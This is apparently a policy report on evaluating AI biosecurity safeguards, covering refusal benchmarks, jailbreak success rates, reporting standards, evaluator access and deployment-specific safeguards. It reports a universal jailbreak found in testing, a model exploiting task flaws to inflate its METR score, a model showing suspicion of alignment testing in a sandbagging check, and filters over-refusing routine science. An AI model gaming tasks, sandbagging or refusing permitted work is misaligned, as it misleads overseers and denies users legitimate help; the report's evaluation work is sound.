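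Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on dangerous prompts. Muse Glimmer refused the most, at 77.1%, followed by Beam at 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B at 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less. It would be a mistake to add Beam's score to SecureBio's list, where it would be well ahead of every open-weight model, because SecureBio had measured GPT-oss-120B at 47.1%, some 14 points below Reflection AI's figure.

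Both organisations used the March 2026 version of the prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference. Random variation between runs can't explain it either, because Reflection AI ran each prompt three times and SecureBio ten, which is enough responses to keep the standard error of the difference to at most 1.7 points. The cause must be systematic, and one candidate is the grading. Reflection AI replaced SecureBio's jury with Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-oss-120B, so GPT-oss-120B graded its own answers. Another candidate is how each organisation configured and served the model. The published results don't show which of these mattered.

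Subtracting 14 points from Beam's score wouldn't correct for the difference, because the procedures didn't shift every model equally. SecureBio measured GLM-5.2 at 33.4%, and Reflection AI's figure for it was no higher than 35.9%. Readers can compare Beam with little besides the 12 other models in Reflection AI's report. For Recommendation 1 to produce comparable numbers, developers would have to share the graders and settings as well as the prompts, or let one evaluator run the test for everyone. SecureBio has run the test on some models. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

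### How much a small gap means

Beam's 97.2% on harmless prompts corresponds to 140 correct responses out of 144. If the prompts were a random sample of the harmless biology questions people might ask, the 95% confidence interval for that score would be about 93% to 99%. A perfect score would have an interval of about 97% to 100%. The intervals overlap, and the other 12 models in Reflection AI's comparison all scored between 97.7% and 100%, so the test gives little reason to think that Beam over-refuses more than most of them.

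Comparing two models prompt by prompt is more sensitive, but it still can't reliably distinguish a gap this small from chance. Suppose one model wrongly refuses four harmless prompts and another refuses none. If the two models were equally prone to over-refusal, all four refusals would still come from the same model one time in eight. With six refusals against none, the chance drops to one in 32, which begins to suggest a real difference.

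The dangerous prompts allow finer comparisons because there are more of them. With 398 prompts, the margin of error on a refusal rate is at most 5 points in either direction. Muse Glimmer's 12.5-point lead over Beam is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but Beam's 3.3-point lead over GPT-oss-120B could easily disappear with a different set.

Breaking the results down by theme, as GovAI's recommendation encourages, makes them much less certain. BioTIER's dangerous themes have between 5 and 32 prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3 of the 12 prompts in the theme that most models miss, and the interval around that 25% runs from 9% to 53%. That is narrow enough to show that Opus 4.7 is much weaker on this theme than its overall rate of 95.5%, but far too wide to rank it against a model that refused four or five. Broad categories like BioTIER's risk sets are better for comparing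 companies, while themes are better for finding gaps that deserve a closer look. SecureBio says it can write a larger test for any single theme that reveals a gap.

All these intervals are rough guides. SecureBio's experts chose prompts to cover the subject rather than drawing them at random, so the sample doesn't represent an exact population. Running each prompt ten times reduces only the variation between runs, so it doesn't solve this problem.

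### What a refusal score leaves out

A refusal rate doesn't measure uplift. BioTIER counts every answer to a dangerous prompt the same way, whether the user gets accurate instructions, subtle errors or something they could have found in a textbook. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper limit on how much information a user could get, and present refusal tests as a complement to uplift studies.

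Beam's results show how widely different measures can diverge. It scored 61% on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, and any score above 31% beats the median expert. Reflection AI also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros make it unlikely that either model can make a typical novice a competent planner in five hours. But one Kimi user scored 56, and the trial was too small, and lacked a group working unaided, to show whether the model or the person was responsible for that score.

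Scoring the quality of answers would bring refusal tests closer to measuring uplift, but the work is slow. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, had 15 specialists rate one model's answers to 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. The specialists judged how accurate, complete and novel each answer was, how likely a user would be to accept it, and how hazardous it would be if made public. Their expertise ranged from microbiology to the covert operations of terrorists and states, because some obstacles to an attack aren't biological. Each specialist received between 200 and 400 answers. BioTIER's first run covered 52 models, so even one answer per prompt would have given experts more than 28,000 answers to read. An automated yes-or-no score is therefore practical for following the whole field,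 while expert ratings make more sense for a few models with worrying refusal scores. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists answer quality among its planned extensions.

Robustness is also on that list, because BioTIER consists of plain questions, each in a single English message. A low score is still a bad sign, since users don't need to trick a model that complies with plain requests, but a high score shows only that the safeguards pass the easiest test. GovAI leaves the harder test, whether safeguards withstand attempts to trick the model, to Recommendation 2.

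BioTIER also puts the danger in the words of the prompt, but in real laboratory work it may be in an attached file. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that looked ordinary but concealed a hazard, usually in the data. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

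Most of those refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked the request before the model had examined the files. The two refusal rates were also strongly correlated across the combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to surface wording, and the routine tasks contained more of the words that trigger them. Claude Opus models, which did well on BioTIER, had the highest refusal rates on both kinds of task. Their BioTIER scores are still good evidence of how they handle plain questions, but not of whether an agent would notice a toxin in a sequence file.

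The trade-off isn't fixed, however. LatchBio, a company that helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, later tested xAI's Grok 4.6 and found that it refused more than half of the concealed hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks. No other model it tested had done both. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from its own reasoning about the task, while the other models' refusals came mostly from filters.

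### Who draws the line

For every refusal test, someone must decide what a model should refuse. SecureBio developed its categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other outside experts. Over three rounds of review, it removed prompts on which the reviewers couldn't agree. Marshall and colleagues still acknowledge that the classification involves subjective judgment and that debatable cases may remain. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, but SecureBio says its funders had no part in choosing the categories, writing the prompts or analysing the results.

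Wintermute and colleagues go further and argue that no single pattern of refusal is correct. They think a chatbot open to everyone should meet a different standard from a platform for verified scientists. They point out that their routine tasks come from published papers, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published the methods. They don't treat every such refusal as an error, because a developer might have reasons to be that strict.

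This disagreement is a good argument for GovAI's breakdown. If a company publishes only one refusal rate, readers have to accept the benchmark's definition of what is dangerous. With separate figures, a reader who thinks the public should have access to dual-use methods can ignore the dual-use set and look only at Catastrophe Avoidance. Developers could agree to report the same categories without first agreeing on which to block. However, the breakdown doesn't help with disputes within a category, and the theme that most models miss may be the subject of such a dispute.

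### When developers can see the test

SecureBio gives developers access to BioTIER on request so that they can test models before release. SecureBio hopes companies will use the categories to find weak spots and improve their safeguards across whole topics. But access also lets a company train its model to recognise the 398 dangerous prompts, or tune a filter to catch them, which would raise its score without making it any harder to get answers to similar requests.

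The usual defence against training on the test prompts is to keep some of them hidden. SecureBio held out a set of prompts during development, which it can use later to check whether a model has seen the others. If a model refuses 95% of the shared prompts and 70% of the hidden ones, and the two sets are equally difficult, the developer has probably trained it to refuse the shared prompts. With 100 hidden prompts, though, a gap might have to reach about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using hidden prompts can also expose them. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the prompts there, and the developer could record them.

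NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced in July (NIST, 2026), tests models on data that NIST tries to keep away from developers altogether. Outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets, and companies volunteer their models. NIST then runs the tests in a closed environment with the same data and scoring for every model. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. It also mentions data that nobody would want to distribute publicly, a description that fits dangerous biology prompts well.

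So far, AITE is more useful as a template for a blind refusal test than as a place to run one. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none covers refusals or biological misuse. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks over four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

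Unlike a blind test of image analysis, a blind test of refusals would also have to cover a company's filters, which often run separately from the model and produced most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded. If a company submitted only its model, the test would measure a different system from the one the public uses. The company would have to submit its filters as well, or the evaluator would have to send the prompts through the public service and accept that they might not stay secret.

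## What developers and outside evaluators would have to report

BioTIER measures how a model responds to plain requests, but some people will keep trying after a refusal. In Recommendation 2, GovAI asks developers to report in a standard way how robust their safeguards are, including how easily someone can bypass them and how well the model performs after a bypass. Suppose one company reports that its filters stopped 98% of attacks, and another that experts spent 100 hours without finding a way through. These results have no unit in common, so a reader can't tell which company has the stronger protection.

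### Why an attack success rate needs its conditions

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to bypass a safeguard that succeed. A user who fails can usually try again, so even a low rate can give a persistent user a high chance of success. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% rate and 50 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A company could truthfully report that this safeguard stops 98% of attempts, or that it stops only about 36% of the people who try 50 times.

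| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 2% per attempt | Chance at 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If the success rate falls tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a large gain if attempts are slow, expensive or likely to attract attention, and a smaller one if the attacker can easily make more attempts.

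The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. A developer that published only the 7% would appear to have much better safeguards than one that published the 50%.

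Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance of getting through, or that 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a blocked request 50 times achieves nothing. Attackers may also learn from their failures, making later attempts more likely to succeed. A company can reduce their chances by suspending accounts after suspicious requests. If it stopped everyone after five attempts, a 2% rate would give each account only about a 10% chance of success. Evaluators can avoid guessing by making repeated attempts and reporting the share of requests that got through after one, ten and fifty.

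Anyone reporting zero successes would also have to report the number of attempts. If evaluators try 100 times and always fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a 2% rate with the same confidence takes 149 failures in a row.

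OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside evaluators, adds the expected cost per success, which combines the success rate with effort. If an attempt costs $3 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $150 on average. OpenAI reasons that a low success rate can still matter in practice if the attacker in question could afford to keep trying.

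Even the cost per success can mislead when one attack pattern works for many requests. OpenAI calls such a pattern a universal jailbreak. Expert testers at the UK's AISI found one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it worked across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied for the test. Once someone has found such a pattern, an average that includes earlier failed attempts no longer reflects the cost of the next harmful answer. A report would have to state how long testers took to find the pattern and the share of dangerous topics on which it worked.

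### What an attacker gets after a bypass

GovAI also wants reports to cover how models perform after a bypass, because an attacker can get past a safeguard without getting useful help. Suppose two models each answer 50% of the questions on a biology test correctly with their safeguards off, and evaluators bypass those safeguards equally often, so the attack success rates are identical. If one model still scores 45% after a bypass and the other scores 15%, an attacker gains far more from bypassing the first model's safeguards.

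Running an existing capability test this way is fairly easy because the questions already have answers. It would show whether the attack itself damages the model's reasoning, but not whether the model gives good answers to openly dangerous requests, which aren't on most capability tests. Specialists would have to judge those answers, as Ackerman and colleagues' 15 experts did, and the most useful answers would also be the most hazardous to store and share.

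The definition of a successful attack also matters. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave useful material after saying that it couldn't help, and an evaluator who looked only for statements of refusal would wrongly count those responses as blocked attacks. Counting every response without a refusal as a successful attack would also be a mistake, because it would include answers that are vague or wrong.

A comparable robustness report would therefore need at least these fields:

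| Field | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Tries allowed per request, and whether testers could learn from failures | The same safeguard can look 98% or 36% effective |
| Time and cost | Hours spent, computing budget, and cost per success | A brief test looks as reassuring as a thorough one |
| Evaluator skill | Experience in biology and in testing AI safeguards | Readers take a novice's failure as evidence about experts |
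| Access | The configuration, the safeguards that were active, and what testers knew about them | The result may describe a system that the public doesn't use |
| Definition of success | What counts as harmful help, and who or what graded it | Evaluators count partial answers differently |
| Quality of the answer | The model's score after a bypass, next to its score without safeguards | A useless answer counts as much as an expert one |

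Filling in these fields makes results interpretable, but readers still can't always rank them. If experts needed 40 hours to get past one company's safeguards and novices needed 400 attempts to get past another's, readers can't tell which company did better, even though both reports are complete. Someone has to test both systems under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, does this by setting a minimal standard for resistance to a fixed set of widely accessible attacks, and it finds that several frontier models don't yet meet that standard.

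A fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as a fixed set of questions, because a developer can defend against those specific attacks. Passing is also weak evidence that a model would withstand experts who devise their own. OpenAI argues that a claim about expert misuse requires the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and that a test with too large a budget would exaggerate the danger. A shared fixed test can rank companies, but an open-ended search is better evidence of whether any of them is safe against a capable attacker.

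### The STREAM standard and the reports of 2025

Capability tests already have a reporting standard like the one GovAI wants for robustness. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They based the standard on reporting guidelines for clinical trials and on the machine learning reproducibility checklists that conferences such as NeurIPS have used for submitted papers.

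STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some of them are alternatives, because a test that people grade requires different details from one that a model grades, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The groups cover:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, with an example question
- the number of questions and the way they are graded
- the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation
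- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the human baseline or another point of comparison
- the interpretation of the results

The last group of items goes well beyond what scientific papers usually contain. Developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, predict how models will perform in the near future, state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about the results. These items would help a reader judge whether the test could have influenced the release, since a company that received its results the night before a launch probably wasn't going to act on them.

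Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three researchers met to settle any differences. They rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and sent the ratings to the companies to give them a chance to object.

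Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one, but no single report came close to combining these good practices. For any one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's report at least partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and Claude Opus 4's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for a test about laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk. The easiest improvement was for companies to copy one another's practices. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals.

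The version of a test can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader who didn't know the test well couldn't have known that this choice could hide a nine-point improvement.

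None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether they required the model to recall facts or to plan.

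These findings describe how companies reported in early 2025, and cover only companies that already disclosed more than most. Some practices have since changed. OpenAI published its level of concern for individual tests of GPT-5.5, which partly shows what results would have changed its conclusion. But Reed and colleagues had already pointed out, about Anthropic's thresholds, that a separate threshold for each test doesn't show how the company combines the results into a decision.

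The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people applying the same criteria could disagree with their grades. They had also helped write the standard they were grading companies against, and Righetti later co-wrote GovAI's report. More importantly, STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could satisfy every criterion while openly describing a test that is too easy.

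STREAM also excludes red-teaming and uplift studies, so it can't serve as the standard for Recommendation 2 without additions. Its criteria on grading, active safeguards and uncertainty would carry over to robustness tests with little change. But STREAM has no criteria for the number of attempts an attacker gets, the skill of the testers or the quality of answers after a bypass.

### Standards for outside evaluators

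STREAM is written for developers that describe their own tests. When an outside organisation does the testing, readers also need to know what the developer let the evaluator see and whether the evaluator was free to publish what it found. Three proposals address this.

Under OpenAI's playbook, an evaluator should first say whether a test is meant to support a claim about what a model can do, how robust its safeguards are, or how it compares with other models. The claim then determines the harness, OpenAI's name for the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI wants a fixed setup for comparisons and, like the international network, a tailored one for claims about capability.

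OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the token budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so even the best score was only a lower bound.

The playbook's other main requirement is evidence that the score is valid. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The evaluator Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison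 condition. Publishing both the correct answers and the signs of suspicion lets readers decide how far to trust the good behaviour.

OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents. This suggestion deserves some caution because OpenAI is also one of the companies under evaluation, and a harness built by one competitor could suit that competitor's models better than others. Evaluators could check for this by repeating the comparison with someone else's harness. OpenAI also accepts a fixed set of several harnesses as an alternative to a single one.

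Independence is the main subject of AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 to its own assessments:

- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, as well as a version close to the one that the public will get, and discloses which it received.
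- It says so publicly if its access was insufficient.
- It discloses its funding and refuses any that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- It lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove results to hide poor performance.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows why these disclosures are useful. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours conversing with them and found that they refused or redirected dangerous requests fairly consistently. The report also discloses that SecureBio did not systematically test whether the safeguards could be circumvented. Without that disclosure, the finding could be mistaken for evidence of strong safeguards. A company's summary could easily have left it out,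 which is presumably why SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's.

AEF-1 requires sufficient access to evaluate the characteristics in question, but it doesn't specify what access each characteristic requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap.

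| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about its safeguards | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs ("black-box") | A list of the safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model further on their own data ("grey-box") | How the filters work and how well they perform | A significant jump in capability |
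| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal workings ("white-box") | Direct access to the filters and to the data used to train refusals | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that evaluators miss. An evaluator who can only send requests can test only a tiny part of what people might ask. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. The internal signals available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and design, and a record of weaknesses evaluators found in a filter would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, and by keeping the model on the developer's servers.

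Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's window for evaluating GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A label such as AL2 can't replace a full description of access, because an evaluator with deep access for three days may find less than one with ordinary access for a month.

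The proposals agree on more than they dispute. All of them treat the configuration and the evaluators' access or effort as essential to interpreting a result, and all accept that some details should stay private. This agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because several of the documents share authors. Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio co-wrote STREAM, and the bibliography of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists them among AEF-1's authors. Still, OpenAI arrived at many of the same reporting fields from a developer's perspective.

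| Proposal | What it covers best | What Recommendation 2 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | How developers describe capability benchmarks | Any treatment of attacks on safeguards |
| OpenAI's playbook | The claim, the tested system, the budget and checks on validity | The testers' skill and funding, and the quality of answers after a bypass |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Access, independence and control over publication | A common measure of robustness, such as attempts or cost per success |
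| Access levels | What evaluators could see and do, and for how long | Rules for reporting the results |

A combined template could fill most of these gaps, but according to UK AISI, members of the international network have left open how flexible templates should be, because evaluations vary so widely. If templates were too flexible, every report would still contain different details. A template could require only the fields for attempts, time, skill, access, success and answer quality, and let evaluators describe everything else as they see fit.

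### What to publish and what to withhold

Fully disclosing a robustness test would mean publishing any attack that worked, which nobody in this debate wants to do. The usual answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is an early industry version of this idea and applies to uplift studies and red-teaming as well as benchmarks.

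*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without being able to misuse it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

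This division fits Recommendation 2 well, because most of the fields that make robustness results comparable are numbers and conditions. For example, reporting that two experienced testers needed 30 hours doesn't reveal what they did. ISED advises evaluators to withhold from the public any feature of the metrics or protocol that could help malicious actors, but a company could stretch that advice to cover almost anything. A standard would be harder to abuse if it listed the fields that companies must always publish and required a reason for leaving out anything else.

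Publishing numbers can still do some harm. If a public table shows that one company's safeguards fail after two hours and another's after 200, attackers learn where to start. McCaslin and colleagues call this an attention hazard, because publication draws notice to an opportunity without explaining how to use it. Evaluators can reduce the hazard by telling the developer first and publishing after a fix. The published figure then describes a safeguard that is no longer in use, so the report has to give the date and version of the test.

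Trade secrets are a different problem, because keeping them protects the company more than the public. A developer may not want to reveal how it gets the best performance from its model, but without those details readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort to bring out its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. This is much better than relying on the company's own word. But the statements would support comparisons only if the independent bodies checked the same points for every company. A general assurance that the testing followed good practice wouldn't be enough.

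Redactions need a similar check. SecureBio removes hazardous material and protected intellectual property from its public reports, and says whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Readers can't verify that judgment, but it comes from the evaluator rather than the company whose model was tested.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as BioTIER's hidden prompts, but testing a model on its developer's servers normally means handing over the questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a pilot in August 2026 tried to avoid this. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Gemini on prompts that Google was never allowed to see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from the evaluators. The system relied partly on hardware that can prove which software it is running. Some trust was still needed, because Google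 remained one of the parties the guarantee depends on and the pilot couldn't verify some things.

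## Why one model needs a separate evaluation for each deployment

In Recommendation 3, GovAI asks developers to judge their safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. A robustness report can be complete in every field and still describe only one of the products a company builds on a model. Readers who care about the other products need a reason to think the result applies to those too.

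GovAI's reason for doubting this, spelled out, has three premises:

1. Some safeguards sit outside the model, in filters, account checks and monitoring systems.
2. Companies vary these safeguards by access tier and platform.
3. Varying them changes what people can get out of the model.

If all three are true, a result for one deployment holds for another only where the two match in every part that affects the result. A company that sold one product with one set of protections would still need only one evaluation. A reassuring result can, however, carry over from a looser deployment to a stricter one, though not the other way, because a deployment that is safe without a filter will almost certainly be safe with one.

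The first two premises are easy to check in companies' own documents. Checking the third requires measurement, and much of the best evidence comes from a model that Anthropic released in two forms in June 2026.

### One set of weights, several products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained network. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers (separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse) covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other classifiers look for attempts to copy the model's abilities and for work on building rival frontier models. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. At launch, Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biology researchers. (Both models went offline for a time after the launch, when the US government imposed temporary export controls, as Fortune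 (2026) reported.)

| Version | Who uses it | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | On | On |
| Claude Mythos 5 in Project Glasswing | Vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Planned biology programme | A small number of life scientists | On | Removed |
| Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's capability tests | Evaluators | Off | Off |

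Anthropic describes the Glasswing version of Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, which implies that the biology safeguards stay on. The system card's biology scores for Mythos 5 come from a model without deployment safeguards. The name "Mythos 5" therefore covers two configurations, and the biology scores are not for the one Glasswing partners have.

Fable 5 also behaves differently from one product to another. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The API, which developers use to build software on the model, blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to the same fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers can't turn it off.

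This difference could greatly change a benchmark score. Suppose an evaluator ran BioTIER's 144 harmless biology prompts on Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry, so through the API most of those prompts might count as wrongly blocked. In the app, Opus 4.8 would answer many of them, so the false-positive rate could be close to Opus 4.8's, and neither rate would apply to Fable 5 in every deployment.

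Anthropic's documents contain a similar pair of results. A chart in the launch announcement shows Fable 5 making no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but in the system card, Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Both are correct, because Anthropic produced the chart with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, whereas for most users, Opus 4.8 answers those requests. Opus 4.8 can do some of this work, though it is much weaker than Mythos 5. On a test that involves exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 without safeguards.

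### What happens to a score when one part changes

Anthropic tested how often its models gave harmless responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the test through the API with no system prompt, then again under the conditions of its chat product, claude.ai, including a near-final version of that product's system prompt. It also measured how often the models refused harmless requests on the same subjects.

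| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5 gave about half as many harmful responses as it did through the API (1.49% instead of 3.06%). For Sonnet 4.6, the reduction was only about a quarter. As a result, Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of the three models through the API but the worst on claude.ai, where it trailed Fable 5 by only 0.22 percentage points. A buyer who compared the models using the API results would have the wrong ranking for claude.ai.

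Some protections exist only in the system prompt. Anthropic found that Fable 5 sometimes gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs when a user framed the request as harm reduction. Before release, it changed the model's default system prompt, and the behaviour on claude.ai improved significantly. A company that builds its own product through the API writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume its product has this protection.

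The 0.01% over-refusal figure should also be reported with the configuration used in the test. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's biology safeguards were overly broad at launch, which seems inconsistent with almost no over-refusal. One likely explanation is that Anthropic ran the test with model switching active, so a harmless question answered by Opus 4.8 didn't count as refused. The mix of test questions may also have affected the figure.

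The software around a model can affect its test score. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, with up to 16 points per flaw. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points when it worked without interruption. When the surrounding software sent it a message to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 10.75. The gain was about 3%, so evaluators could reasonably tolerate this difference between two tests if they reported it, but they would need to run both tests to know that.

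Giving a model more tools or data doesn't always improve its performance. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics had models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would still assemble properly. Each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one, it could use only its own reasoning, and in another it could also use ESM-2, a specialised protein model. In the other three, it could train its own model on public data about a related virus, on a general protein database, or on both.

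Four of the models, including Opus 4.8, did worse with the data on the related virus than with reasoning alone or with ESM-2, probably because the data was misleading for this task. Mythos 5 performed about equally well in every condition. An evaluator who gave every model the data, assuming that more resources bring out more ability, would have underestimated the other four models and overestimated Mythos 5's lead.

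In other cases, the danger comes from combining a model with particular tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialised biological tool may together have capabilities that separate tests of each would miss. Anthropic's protein designers saw a benign example when Mythos 5, given protein design and bioinformatics tools but no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose where on a target a drug should bind, picked and ran the tools, and recovered when they failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends testing the complete combination of agent and tools, including whether small errors cascade and whether operators can interrupt the agent, neither of which can be measured by testing the model alone.

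In another of the Dyno tests, models studied a set of RNA sequences and designed new ones. They normally had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a second condition, Anthropic gave them 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 all improved on every measure except overall prediction. But all three conditions changed at once, so we can't tell whether the models learned from the reports or just benefited from the extra time and tokens. To learn which deployments need a new test, an evaluator would have to vary the time, tokens and reports one at a time.

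A model's score can depend on its reasoning effort setting. Fable 5 earned its best score on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, at "high" effort rather than "max", so testing only at the highest setting can miss a model's best performance. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported all its results for the model Kimi K3 at max effort, the default at launch. *Kimi K3* (2026) says low- and high-effort modes will come later, and the published scores don't cover those modes.

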